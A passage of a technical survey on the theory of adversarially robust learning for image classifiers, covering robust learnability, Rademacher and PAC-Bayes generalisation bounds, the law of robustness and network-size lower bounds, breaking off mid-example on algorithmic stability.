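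Now suppose that the data come from only $2m$ of the inputs, and that the learner sees $m$ examples, all with the label $+1$. Many classifiers have no fault near any of these examples, so their robust training error is zero. Each of these classifiers has its $m$ faults around inputs that the learner hasn't seen. At least half of the unseen inputs are among the $2m$ that the data come from, but the learner can't tell which. On average, at least $m/2$ of the faults therefore fall around those $2m$ inputs, and the robust error is at least a quarter. Montasser and colleagues combine one such class for every $m$, so that no sample size is enough for the combined class.

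A majority vote of any three classifiers solves this problem. No two classifiers share a fault, so the vote labels every point $+1$ and is therefore robust, but it isn't a member of the class.

Montasser and colleagues prove that a vote among classifiers can learn robustly for every class of finite VC dimension and every attacker. Their learner finds classifiers that are robust on small subsets of the training data. It combines them by boosting, which gives more weight to points that earlier classifiers got wrong, until at least 5/9 of the votes are right at every permitted perturbation of every training example. It then discards some of the classifiers. The final vote depends on only a few training examples, which limits how much it can overfit the others. For a robust error of $\eta$, the learner needs about $v\,v^*/\eta$ examples, ignoring logarithms, where $v$ is the VC dimension and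 $v^*$ is a related quantity that can approach $2^{v+1}$. For linear classifiers, $v^*$ is only proportional to $v$.

This result rules out a general proof that, when the VC dimension is finite, low robust training error guarantees low robust test error. It doesn't show that adversarial training generalises poorly for this reason. The class is artificial, with isolated faults placed by hand, and it leaves out the obvious robust classifier that always outputs $+1$. Minimising robust training error does work when the set of possible robust-error patterns also has finite VC dimension. Networks with 32-bit parameters meet that condition because there are finitely many of them. The line between proper and improper learning is also not sharp for networks, since a vote among several networks is itself a larger network.

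### A near-optimal learner

Finite VC dimension is sufficient for robust learning but not necessary. If an attacker can turn any input into any other, only the two constant classifiers can be robust, and one example shows which to use. This holds even if the class contains every possible classifier and so has infinite VC dimension.

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, found a quantity that is finite exactly when a class is robustly learnable. They also gave a learner whose worst-case error with $2n-1$ examples is at most four times the best that any learner can achieve with $n$. The learner uses a graph whose nodes are all the datasets of $n$ examples that some member of the class labels robustly. An edge joins two datasets that agree on $n-1$ examples and whose remaining examples have opposite labels and overlapping perturbation sets. An attacker could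 turn those two examples into the same input, and no answer would be right for both. For each edge, the learner chooses in advance which example to get right, in a way that keeps the average number of errors per dataset low. The graph is infinite for real-valued inputs, so the result shows what is possible but does not provide a practical algorithm.

Adversarial training uses only the perturbations of the training examples. Montasser and colleagues call such methods local, and prove that every local method fails on some problem that another learner can solve with no data. In their example the inputs form columns of three points. The top point has the label $+1$, the bottom point has the label $-1$, and the attacker can reach the middle point from only one of them, chosen by a coin toss in each column. A learner given the attacker's options everywhere labels each middle point to match the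 point from which the attacker can reach it. A local method has to guess the middle point's label in every column it hasn't seen, and its expected robust error is at least one sixth.

The example depends on an attacker whose options change unpredictably from one input to the next. An $\ell_p$ ball has the same shape around every input, so the theorem doesn't show that adversarial training is far from optimal against norm-bounded attacks.

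### Rademacher complexity

VC dimension ignores the data. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can fit random noise on the actual training inputs. Give each example a random sign $\sigma_i=\pm1$, find the function whose losses match the signs best, and average over the signs:

$$\mathfrak R(\mathcal H)=\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,h(x_i,y_i)\Big],\qquad h(x,y)=\ell(f(x),y).$$

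If the loss lies between 0 and $C$, then with 99% probability every $f$ in the class satisfies

$$R(f)\le R_n(f)+2\,\mathfrak R(\mathcal H)+\frac{4.9\,C}{\sqrt n}.$$

With 50,000 examples and $C=1$, the last term is only 0.02. For robust risk the same inequality holds with adversarial Rademacher complexity, which puts the attack inside the sum:

$$\mathfrak R(\tilde{\mathcal H})=\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}h(x_i+\delta,y_i)\Big].$$

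If a class can fit any labels, even under attack, then for any random signs it contains a network that is wrong exactly where the sign is $+1$. The complexity is therefore about one half, and the bound allows a gap of 1. The random-label experiment of Dong, Xu and colleagues shows that real networks come close to fitting any labels under attack, so a useful bound can't cover every network of their size. Most bounds restrict the class further by limiting the size of the weights.

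### Linear classifiers and dimension

Khim and Loh (2018) and Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2019) introduced adversarial Rademacher complexity and bounded it for linear classifiers. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker lowers every margin by the same amount, $\epsilon\|w\|_1$. When the examples have random signs, these equal amounts mostly cancel, and the sum of $n$ signs typically has size $\sqrt n$. The attack therefore adds at most

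$$\frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt n}\,\max_w\|w\|_1$$

to the complexity of the scores. If the class limits $\|w\|_1$ to $W$, the dimension of the input doesn't matter. If it limits $\|w\|_2$ to $W$, then $\|w\|_1$ can be as large as $W\sqrt d$, and the extra term becomes $\epsilon W\sqrt{d/n}$.

*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) states the general form of the bound, which is due to Awasthi, Frank and Mohri. For an $\ell_r$ attack and weights with $\|w\|_s\le W$, the bound depends on the dimension $d$ through the factor $\max\{d^{\,1-1/r-1/s},1\}$. This factor equals 1 when $r=s=2$, so an $\ell_2$ attack on weights with bounded $\ell_2$ norm adds no dependence on dimension. A lower bound that Xiao and colleagues quote also contains the factor, so it is not just a product of the proof.

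But the extra term is small for images. With $W=1$, 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and $\epsilon=8/255$ in $\ell_\infty$, it is 0.008. The usual bound on the clean complexity is the typical $\ell_2$ norm of an input divided by $\sqrt n$, which is about 0.125 for images with the same norm as a mid-grey one, so the attack raises the total by about 6%.

### Why the proof breaks for deep networks

A common proof for ordinary networks removes one layer at a time. It bounds the complexity of $l$-layer networks by the product of a constant, the largest allowed norm of the last layer, and the complexity of $(l-1)$-layer networks. Repeating this step leaves a linear class. Every step uses the same fixed training inputs.

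Under attack the inputs are no longer fixed, because the worst perturbation of $x_i$ depends on every layer of the network. When the proof removes the last layer, the remaining layers still receive the inputs that are worst for the full network. These are generally not the worst inputs for the shorter network, so the remaining quantity isn't the adversarial complexity of shorter networks, and the proof can't repeat the step. Another standard proof, which compares networks with similar weights on the same inputs, has the same problem because each network has its own worst inputs.

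Earlier work on deeper networks replaced the worst-case loss with a substitute that is easier to analyse. Gao and Wang (2021), for example, used the loss after a single FGSM step. Such results bound the complexity of the substitute but not the robust generalisation gap. Gao and Wang also had to assume that the size of the loss gradient never falls below some positive value, and their bound becomes infinite as that value goes to zero.

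Xiao and colleagues solve the problem with what they call intermediate adversarial examples. Suppose that the worst loss within the ball around $x$ is 0.9 for one network and 0.6 for another. At the first network's worst input, the first network has loss 0.9 and the second has at most 0.6. The two networks therefore differ by at least 0.3 at this one shared input. In general, for any two networks there is a point $\bar x$ in the ball with

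$$\big|\tilde h_1(x,y)-\tilde h_2(x,y)\big|\le\big|h_1(\bar x,y)-h_2(\bar x,y)\big|,$$

where $\tilde h$ is the worst-case loss. If two networks are close at every input in the ball, their worst-case losses are close too, and the proof never needs to know where the attack ends up.

The rest of the proof is a count. Networks with similar weights have similar outputs, so a finite grid of weight settings approximates every network in the class. The logarithm of the number of grid points is roughly proportional to the number of weights, and a standard integral turns this count into a bound on the complexity. Consider fully connected networks with $l$ layers and at most $h$ units per layer, counting the input. Let $M_j$ be the limit on the Frobenius norm of layer $j$, which is the square root of the sum of its squared weights, and let $B$ be the largest norm of a training input. For $p\le2$ and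 activations such as the ReLU, the bound is

$$\mathfrak R(\tilde{\mathcal H})\le O\!\left(\frac{(B+\epsilon)\,h\sqrt{l\log l}\,\prod_{j=1}^lM_j}{\sqrt n}\right).$$

For $\ell_\infty$ attacks there is an additional factor of $\sqrt d$.

### The size of the bound

Take a modest network with five layers of width 512 and a Frobenius norm of 10 in each layer. Scale the inputs so that $B+\epsilon=1$, and use 50,000 examples. With the constant dropped, the bound is

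$$\frac{512\times\sqrt{5\ln5}\times10^5}{\sqrt{50{,}000}}\approx650{,}000$$

for a loss of at most 1. The full theorem has a constant of 24 and a slightly larger logarithm, which together raise the figure to about 20 million. Even without the constant, about $2\times10^{16}$ examples would be necessary to bring the bound down to 1.

However small the weights are, the theorem's bound is weaker than a trivial one until the number of examples passes about 2 million. The network's output can't be larger than $(B+\epsilon)\prod_jM_j$, and for a loss that changes no faster than the output, this alone limits the complexity to the same value. The theorem's bound is that value multiplied by $h\sqrt{l\log l}/\sqrt n$, which is 6.5 here.

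Xiao and colleagues also prove that, for some activation function and some dataset, the adversarial complexity of the scores is at least a constant times $(B+\epsilon)\prod_jM_j/\sqrt n$. This expression is about 450 in the example, so removing the dependence on width and depth would still leave a vacuous bound. They acknowledge this and report that the bounds for their own networks exceed $10^9$ on CIFAR-10.

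### Weight norms in trained networks

A bound that is far too large could still rank networks correctly. Xiao and colleagues tested this on 88 networks of the VGG family, with 11 to 19 layers, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The product of the layers' Frobenius norms was consistently larger after adversarial training than after ordinary training. For the 19-layer network on CIFAR-10, the errors were:

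| Training | Inputs | Training error | Test error | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Clean | 0% | 10.45% | 10.45 |
| Adversarial | Clean | 0% | 26.34% | 26.34 |
| Adversarial | Attacked | 0.02% | 58.92% | 58.90 |

They attribute the difference between the first two rows to the larger weights. This is plausible, but adversarial training changes much more than the size of the weights. They attribute the difference between the last two rows, which describe the same network, to the factors in the bound that don't depend on the weights. That explanation is weak, because pixel values are at most 1, so in the $\ell_\infty$ norm an attack of 8/255 raises $B+\epsilon$ by about 3%, while the measured gap more than doubles. The adversarial bound also has a factor of $h\sqrt{\log l}$ that the best clean bound lacks, but this may come from the different methods of proof.

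Changing the weight decay is a more direct test. With adversarial training, weight decay reduced both the product of norms and the robust generalisation gap. Stronger weight decay narrowed the gap further for the 16-layer network, but it also raised the training error, and at 0.009 the network learned nothing. The gap therefore shrank partly because the network fit the training set less well, as also happened when Singla and colleagues replaced the ReLU. The smallest product of norms in these adversarial runs was $6.0\times10^{12}$, still three times the value for ordinary training.

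Xiao and colleagues hypothesise that networks with small weights can't fit the attacked training examples, so training has to move to larger weights that generalise worse. This does not fit well with the comparison by Dong, Xu and colleagues, in which the size of the weights did not reliably track the robust generalisation gap.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds replace the size of the class with a distance between two distributions over weights. One is fixed before training, and the other is the trained weights plus random noise. If a network still works with a lot of noise in its weights, the data didn't have to specify those weights precisely, so the distance can be small, which makes the bound tighter.

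Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, set out the main results side by side. For clean error, a bound by Neyshabur and colleagues limits the gap to roughly

$$\frac{B\,l\sqrt{h\ln(lh)\,\Phi}}{\gamma\sqrt n},\qquad\Phi=\prod_{j=1}^l\|W_j\|_2^2\;\sum_{j=1}^l\frac{\|W_j\|_F^2}{\|W_j\|_2^2},$$

leaving out constants and a small term. Here $\|W_j\|_2$ is the spectral norm, the most that layer $j$ can stretch any vector, and $\|W_j\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm. The training error in this bound also counts examples that the network gets right by a margin of less than $\gamma$.

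Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018) derived a version of the bound for specific attacks such as FGSM. It has a large extra factor that grows with the product of the spectral norms, and it again assumes a minimum size for the gradient. Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023) removed both. For an $\ell_2$ attack, their bound differs from the clean one only in that $B$ becomes $B+\epsilon$ and the errors and margins are measured on attacked inputs.

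Spectral norms are often much smaller than Frobenius norms, which lowers the bound. If each layer of the five-layer example has spectral norm 2 and the margin is 1, the expression above is about 500, against 650,000 for the Rademacher bound, but this is still vacuous. Jin and colleagues drop the usual assumption that the noise in different weights is independent, and derive a bound that depends on the correlations between weights. They use it to design a training penalty on those correlations, which improved robustness in their experiments, though this does not show that the bound predicts the gap.

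### Concave certificates

Chu bounds the difference between the adversarial and clean complexities directly. The worst-case loss on an example is its clean loss plus the rise that the attack causes. The two complexities therefore differ by at most the largest average rise on the training set for any network in the class. For a fully connected network with ReLU activations, this gives

$$\big|\mathfrak R(\tilde{\mathcal H})-\mathfrak R(\mathcal H)\big|\le\epsilon\,\max\prod_{j=1}^l\|W_j\|,$$

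where the maximum is over the networks in the class and the norm measures how far a layer can stretch a perturbation. Width, depth and input size appear only through the norms. But the right-hand side doesn't shrink as the number of examples grows, and the clean complexity still needs a bound of its own.

Chu also proposes concave complexity, a measure based on how fast the loss can rise as the data move. The resulting bound on the generalisation gap is the largest rise in loss when the data distribution moves as far as the training set is from the true distribution. In $d$ dimensions that distance shrinks like $n^{-1/d}$. For a network the size of GPT-3, with 96 layers, width 12,288 and a billion examples, Chu compares a factor of 8.13 from the bound of Xiao and colleagues with 0.998 from the new one.

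The second number is smaller, but it is close to 1 because the examples barely reduce it. At this dimension, halving $n^{-1/d}$ takes $2^{12{,}288}$ times as many examples. Even for CIFAR-10 images, the factor is $2^{3{,}072}$. Both numbers leave out the weight norms, so neither is a bound on the gap. Chu calls this dependence on dimension an open problem.

For linear classifiers, concave complexity is no larger with an attack than without one. Chu argues that this reflects reality better than the Rademacher bounds do, because perturbations only shift the losses. The Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues is a counterexample to this view, because an attack in that model can reduce an accurate linear classifier to chance. The gap did not grow sharply with width or depth in Chu's experiments, but the experiments used only 1,000 MNIST images and a single-step attack, which is too small a test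 to settle how the gap behaves on harder data.

### Robust and clean bounds compared

To explain why robustness generalises worse than clean accuracy, a theory has to give clearly different values for the two gaps. The 19-layer network above allows a simple check, because its clean gap of 26 points and robust gap of 59 points come from the same weights. The weight norms therefore cancel in the ratio of the robust PAC-Bayes bound to the clean one. An $\ell_\infty$ change of 8/255 has an $\ell_2$ length of at most 1.74, so for images of length 28, replacing $B$ with $B+\epsilon$ raises the bound by 6%. Only the margin could account for the rest of the difference. An attack does lower margins, but both bounds are vacuous, so their ratio does not predict the ratio between the gaps.

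None of these bounds proves that deep networks generalise worse under attack than on clean data. Comparing two upper bounds can't prove it, since either may be loose. A proof needs a lower bound on the robust error that exceeds an upper bound on the clean error. Schmidt and colleagues give such a proof for Gaussian data, and Montasser and colleagues give one for proper learners on an artificial class. For networks that can fit random labels under attack, a proof of good generalisation has to use more than the class, such as the structure of the data or the way training selects one network. Algorithmic stability, which limits how much a single training example can change the result, is one attempt to use the training procedure.

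## How large a robust network must be

Bounds on the robust generalisation gap don't establish whether any setting of the weights gives a network of the usual size low robust error on new data. Robust expressive power is the ability of networks of a given size to represent a robust classifier, regardless of whether training would find it. If no setting of the weights gives low robust error on new data, a larger network or a different architecture is needed, because more data and better training can't help.

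### The law of robustness

A model with $n$ free parameters can usually fit $n$ labels, just as $n$ equations in $n$ unknowns usually have a solution. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting the labels smoothly takes about $d$ times as many parameters, where $d$ is the input dimension. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$, the largest ratio of the change in the output to the Euclidean length of the change in the input. When this constant is small, a small change to the input changes the output only slightly.

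The theorem is about regression with squared error and labels between $-1$ and 1. It has four premises:

- The model has $p$ real parameters of at most polynomial size in $n$ and $d$, and its output changes smoothly with them. Here $p$ counts parameters and has nothing to do with the $p$ in $\ell_p$.
- The labels are noisy. Given the input, the label still has an average variance of $\sigma^2>0$.
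- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function is nearly constant across them. For every bounded function with Lipschitz constant $L$ and every $t\ge0$,
$$\Pr\big[|f(x)-\mathbb E f|\ge t\big]\le 2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{dt^2}{2cL^2}\Big).$$
- The model fits the training labels better than the noise level, with a mean squared error of at most $\sigma^2-\kappa$ for some $\kappa>0$.

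With high probability, every model that meets these conditions then satisfies, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\kappa}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

When inputs are scaled to a length of about 1, isoperimetry holds with constant $c$ for Gaussian inputs and for inputs drawn uniformly from a sphere or cube. The theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions.

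The proof starts with one function, fixed before the data are drawn. Suppose the labels are random, $+1$ or $-1$, and the function has to match them exactly. Its mean is at least 1 away from one of the two labels, so by isoperimetry it equals that label with probability at most $2\exp(-d/(2cL^2))$. For $d=3{,}072$, $c=1$ and $L=10$, this is about 4 in 10 million. Roughly half of the examples have that label, so the function fits all of them with probability at most about $\exp(-nd/(4cL^2))$. A model with $p$ bounded parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ noticeably different functions, ignoring logarithms in the exponent. For one of them to fit, $p$ must be at least of order $nd/L^2$, which rearranges to the bound.

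The other premises are also necessary. Without label noise, a small model might fit every label with a smooth function. Without a limit on the size of the parameters, a single enormous parameter could index a list of functions. Bubeck and Sellke use this idea to build a three-layer network with one adjustable parameter that fits at least three quarters of a set of random labels and is far smoother than the law would allow. The bound also doesn't apply if training stops when the error reaches the noise level, which they connect with the success of early stopping in the experiments of Rice and colleagues. Distilling a large network into a small one doesn't avoid the bound, because the resulting network is still small.

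For smooth functions, no bound of this kind can be much stronger. Bubeck and Sellke give an example that needs only $n(d+1)$ parameters:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n g\big(\|x-x_i\|_2\big)\,y_i,$$

where $g$ falls smoothly from 1 at distance 0 to 0 at distance 1. Random points on a high-dimensional unit sphere are more than 1 apart, so each term affects only the region around its own training input. The function fits every label, and its Lipschitz constant does not grow with $n$ or $d$.

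Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, shows that the rate $\sqrt{nd/p}$ still holds under weaker assumptions, including dependent inputs and, with a sufficiently large sample, inputs that concentrate less tightly. For a model with $K$ outputs, the bound weakens by a factor of at most $\sqrt K$. The factor of $d$ still depends on some form of concentration. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped that assumption and obtained a bound of order $\sqrt{n/p}$, under which the number of parameters needed no longer grows with dimension.

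### Counting parameters for real datasets

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, in a discussion they call highly speculative. Robust accuracy in those experiments jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. With 784 pixels per image, $nd$ is 47 million. But images probably vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels, and an effective dimension between 15 and 150 lowers this to 1 to 10 million.

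"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" estimated that good robust networks for ImageNet would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. This estimate assumes that the data has an effective dimension in the hundreds or thousands. The paper also cites a measured dimension of about 40, which would give only 560 million parameters, although it notes that the relevant dimension depends on the scale of the data. The law therefore can't show whether ImageNet networks were too small until the effective dimension is known.

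For CIFAR-10, $nd$ is $50{,}000\times3{,}072$, or about 154 million. Three of the eight network sizes in the scaling study by Bartoldson and colleagues exceed this, with 178, 267 and 316 million parameters. Yet the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is only about 75%.

One reason is that 154 million is not a real threshold. It comes from setting the Lipschitz constant to 1 and ignoring all other constants. An $\ell_\infty$ change of 8/255 moves a mid-grey image by about 6.3% of its length. If the images have length 1 and the network outputs exactly $\pm1$ on the training set, a Lipschitz constant just under 16 is enough to resist this attack. The count then falls by a factor of 256, to 0.6 million. The constants in the proof lower it much further. Peter gives an explicit version of the bound,

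$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ge\frac{\kappa}{512}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{c\,Q}},$$

where $Q$ is at least $3.9\,p$. For CIFAR-10 with $c=1$ and the largest possible $\kappa$, which is 1, the right-hand side exceeds 1 only for models with fewer than about 150 parameters. Peter did not try to optimise the constants, but as it stands the theorem describes how the requirement grows and doesn't give a usable number for CIFAR-10.

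It is also unclear what value of $n$ to use for these networks, because Bartoldson and colleagues trained them on generated images. Their best network trained on 300 million different images, which makes $nd$ about $9\times10^{11}$, roughly 2,500 times the network's number of parameters. By that count the network is much too small for a smooth fit, but the law applies only if the network's error on those images is below the noise level.

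### Enough parameters, but no robustness

Even if we knew how many parameters a robust network needs, exceeding that number would not guarantee robustness. In *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023) studied two simple models that fit the training data by ordinary least squares, without adversarial training. They measured the sensitivity at a new input $z$ as $\|z\|_2\,\|\nabla f(z)\|_2$, which stays bounded as the problem grows if the model is robust.

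A random features model is a two-layer network in which the first layer keeps its random initial weights and training changes only the last layer. For a wide class of activation functions, its sensitivity is at least of order $n^{1/6}$, however many parameters it has. The neural tangent kernel model approximates a two-layer network by its linear expansion around the initial weights. If its activation function is even, meaning that $\phi(-z)=\phi(z)$, its sensitivity is of order $\sqrt{nd/p}$, so it becomes robust when $p$ reaches order $nd$, the smallest size consistent with the law.

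The result for random features requires the derivative of the activation function to have a nonzero average over Gaussian inputs. This average is zero for every even function, such as $z^2$, but not for $\tanh$. In experiments with random features on synthetic data, MNIST and CIFAR-10, Bombari and colleagues found much higher sensitivity with $\tanh$ than with $z^2$. Two models of the same size can therefore differ greatly in robustness because of their activation functions.

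Bubeck and Sellke's law is also about fitting the training data, whereas robust accuracy is measured on new data. In their own example, a smooth function fits the training set perfectly but returns zero at a new random point on the sphere, because that point is about 1.4 away from every training point. The function is therefore no help in predicting the labels of new inputs.

### From smoothness to robust generalisation

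Bubeck and Sellke called the relation between training error, smoothness and robust generalisation a "fantastic open problem". *Does Order Matter* (2026) takes it up for squared error and $\ell_2$ attacks of radius $\epsilon$. An attack moves the output of an $L$-Lipschitz function by at most $L\epsilon$. If the clean training error is $R_n$, the robust training error is therefore at most $(\sqrt{R_n}+L\epsilon)^2$. No predictor can have an expected error below $\sigma^2$ on new data, so

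$$\text{robust generalisation gap}\;\ge\;\sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{R_n}+L\epsilon\big)^2.$$

With $\sigma^2=0.1$, a perfect fit and $L\epsilon=0.1$, the gap is at least 0.09. A smooth function that has memorised noisy labels stays close to those wrong values across a whole neighbourhood of each training point, so its robust training error stays low. But the lower bound is largest at $\epsilon=0$, where it measures ordinary overfitting to noise, so it can't explain why the gap is larger under attack than on clean data.

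The paper then combines this inequality with Rademacher complexity to bound the Lipschitz constant. Over the whole class of smooth functions, the constant must be at least of order $n^{1/d}$, the same order that Wu, Huang and Zhang found for arbitrary bounded inputs. For CIFAR-10, $n^{1/d}$ is 1.004, so the number of images barely affects the bound. When the analysis covers only functions with low robust error, the order also depends on the attack radius. At a fixed radius, this second bound levels off as $n$ grows, so it eventually becomes weaker than the bound for the whole class.

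Neither bound contains the number of parameters. The paper links smoothness to the robust gap, but it doesn't show how large a network must be to generalise robustly.

### An exponential lower bound

Li and colleagues study network size in their 2022 paper on expressive power. They assume that inputs from different classes are at least a distance $s$ apart, with $s$ more than twice the attack radius, so that a robust classifier exists. This assumption is reasonable for CIFAR-10. In *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) cite a smallest $\ell_\infty$ distance of about 0.21 between images of different classes. For an attack radius of 8/255, this is more than three times the 0.063 that $s$ must exceed.

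A fairly small network can fit a training set robustly. If the radius is less than $s/4$, a ReLU network with about $nd$ parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, can classify every training example correctly under every permitted change. In the worst case, it needs at least on the order of $\sqrt{nd}$ parameters. But robustness on new data can require a network whose size grows exponentially with $d$, even when a linear classifier separates the clean classes.

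The hard example has one input at every point of a grid in the first $d-1$ coordinates, each of which takes one of $K\approx1/s$ values. Each input's class is arbitrary, and its last coordinate is slightly above ½ for one class and slightly below ½ for the other.

Classifying unperturbed inputs requires only the last coordinate. An attacker can set that coordinate to exactly ½, leaving only the position on the grid to determine the class. In the terms of Ilyas and colleagues, the last coordinate is a useful, non-robust feature. The robust information is a table of the classes at the $K^{d-1}$ grid positions, and its entries are unrelated to one another.

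A family of networks that can represent every such table must shatter the grid, so its VC dimension is at least $K^{d-1}$. The VC dimension of ReLU networks grows only polynomially with their number of parameters, so the networks must be exponentially large. A counting argument extends this result to networks that get a small constant fraction of the table wrong. With $s=0.21$ and $d=3{,}072$, the theorem's lower bound is about $10^{347}$ parameters, ignoring a constant.

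The example is also hard because knowing the class at one grid point doesn't help predict the classes at the others. So no learner could complete the table from a realistic training set, even with a network of unlimited size.

Photographs may lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than they have pixels. For data on a $k$-dimensional surface that meets some regularity conditions, Li and colleagues prove that a network of size exponential in roughly $k$ is enough. They also give a lower bound of order

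$$\Big(s\sqrt{d/k}\Big)^{-k/2}.$$

This bound is exponential in $k$ when the term in brackets is a constant below 1. But for $s=0.21$ and $d=3{,}072$, the term exceeds 1 for every $k$ below about 135, so the bound is less than one parameter. If images have an effective dimension of a few dozen, this theorem does not show that a robust network for them must be large.

### A classifier that memorises robustly

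Li and Li (2025), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, used the difference between these sizes to explain why adversarially trained networks do well on clean test images and attacked training images but poorly on attacked test images. They assume that the classes are more than $2\epsilon$ apart and that a network of polynomial size, $f_{\text{clean}}$, classifies clean data well but is not robust. They then combine it with a list of the training examples:

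$$f_S(x)=f_{\text{clean}}(x)\Big(1-\mathbb 1\big\{x\in\textstyle\bigcup_{i}B(x_i,\epsilon)\big\}\Big)+\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,\mathbb 1\big\{x\in B(x_i,\epsilon)\big\}.$$

Here $B(x_i,\epsilon)$ is the norm ball around training input $x_i$, and $\mathbb 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The function returns the stored label inside a ball and equals the clean classifier everywhere else. Balls from different classes can't overlap, so the stored labels never conflict.

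Every permitted change to a training image stays inside its ball, so robust training accuracy is perfect. A new image normally falls outside all the balls. The clean classifier usually labels it correctly there, but an attacker can still fool the classifier. The function therefore has high clean accuracy and a large robust generalisation gap.

A ReLU network can approximate this function at a modest cost. For each training example it needs to compute the distance from $x$ to $x_i$, which takes roughly $d$ parameters, and then apply a soft threshold, which takes two more units. Li and Li compare the sizes as follows, with the last row applying in the worst case:

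| Classifier | Number of parameters |
|---|---|
| Accurate on clean data | polynomial in $d$ (assumed) |
| Also robust on the training set | polynomial in $d$, plus about $nd$ |
| Robust on new data | exponential in $d$ |

The exponential bound extends the 2022 bound to any data that a network of polynomial size can classify correctly without perturbations. The extension is modest because a linear classifier is such a network, so the grid example also meets the wider condition.

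Their experiments confirm that ordinary networks can robustly memorise their training data. On CIFAR-10, making a 34-layer network ten times as wide raised its robust training accuracy from 64.2% to 99.6%. The widest version has about 46 million parameters, less than a third of $nd$. This doesn't show that the network stores examples the way $f_S$ does, and we can't tell from the sizes alone which classifier training will reach. Li and Li study that question separately for a two-layer network.

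*Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) shows that when fitting a training set robustly is much harder than fitting it without an attacker, either robust accuracy on new data has an upper limit, which may be low, or robustness does not generalise.

### Smoother targets need smaller networks

The exponential bounds hold for the worst distribution that meets their conditions, and photographs are not labelled arbitrarily like the points on the grid. Shi and colleagues show that stronger assumptions can remove the exponential requirement. Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that an input $x$ has the label $+1$. They assume that $\eta$ has $\alpha$ bounded derivatives and always differs from ½ by more than some $\zeta>0$. This rules out arbitrary labels on the grid, because a function with many bounded derivatives can't switch freely between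 neighbouring points. They also assume that the classes are at least $2\epsilon$ apart, that the inputs are spread fairly evenly and that the radius is less than a sixth of the smallest distance between two training inputs.

Under these conditions, networks with about

$$\zeta^{-d/\alpha}\log\frac1\zeta+n$$

parameters can fit the training set under attack and also have low robust error on new data. If $\alpha$ is as large as $d$, the first term doesn't grow with the dimension, and the size is roughly linear in $n$. The necessary smoothness is extreme for images, however. With $\zeta=0.1$ and $d=3{,}072$, the factor $\zeta^{-d/\alpha}$ is 10 if $\eta$ has 3,072 bounded derivatives, but about $10^{307}$ if it has ten.

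Shi and colleagues also prove that when the labels are noisy, these networks must have some robust error above the best possible. This excess is of order $(4\epsilon)^d n$, the total volume of balls with twice the attack radius around the training inputs. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255 this is about $10^{-2764}$, leaving out a factor for how unevenly the inputs are spread. Photographs fill a tiny part of the space of possible images, so that factor could be just as extreme in the other direction, and the theorem gives no realistic estimate of the excess. The theorem also proves only that good networks exist, and the construction uses the true distribution, which a learner doesn't know.

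In theory, then, a robust network may need anywhere from roughly $n$ parameters to exponentially many, depending on how regular photographs are. Li and colleagues conjecture that practical networks have low robust test accuracy because their expressive power is limited, but experiments suggest that this is not the main limit at current accuracy levels. Extra training data alone raised the robust accuracy of one CIFAR-10 architecture by almost 9 points, so a network of that size could represent a much more robust classifier than the one it learned from the original images. Under the scaling law of Bartoldson and colleagues, the record network's size also accounts for only about a quarter of its shortfall.

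## Which solution adversarial training finds

A network large enough to be robust may still learn a much less robust classifier, because many settings of its weights fit the attacked training images. These settings can behave very differently on new images. Gradient descent reaches one of them, so some theorists study the training algorithm to try to work out which.

### Algorithmic stability

An algorithm is stable if changing one training example barely changes the result. Let $h(\theta;z)$ be the worst-case loss of a network with weights $\theta$ on an example $z$, and let $A(S)$ be the weights that algorithm $A$ returns for the training set $S$. The algorithm is $\beta$-uniformly stable if, for all training sets $S$ and $S'$ of $n$ examples that differ in only one,

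$$\sup_z\;\mathbb E\big[h(A(S);z)-h(A(S');z)\big]\le\beta,$$

where the expectation is over the random choices made during training. The expected robust generalisation gap is then at most $\beta$. To see why, swap one training example for a new one and train again. The old example is now unseen, but its expected loss has risen by at most $\beta$. On average, then, losses on unseen examples exceed losses on training examples by at most $\beta$.

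For ordinary training, Hardt, Recht and Singer bounded $\beta$ in 2016 by following two runs of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which here updates the weights with one randomly chosen example at a time. One run uses $S$ and the other $S'$, with the same starting weights and random choices. With probability $1/n$, a step uses the example that differs. That step adds at most $2\alpha L$ to the distance between the runs, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the weights. At the remaining steps both runs use the same example, and the distance never grows if the loss is convex in the weights, its gradient changes gradually and $\alpha$ is small enough. After $T$ steps the expected distance is at most $2\alpha LT/n$, so the gap is at most $2\alpha L^2T/n$.

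### Kinks in the worst-case loss

The worst-case loss can have kinks even if the ordinary loss is smooth, because the worst perturbation can jump when the weights change slightly. Take a model that predicts $\theta x$, with squared error, a single example $x=1$, $y=1$, and an attacker who can change $x$ by 0.1. The worst-case loss is

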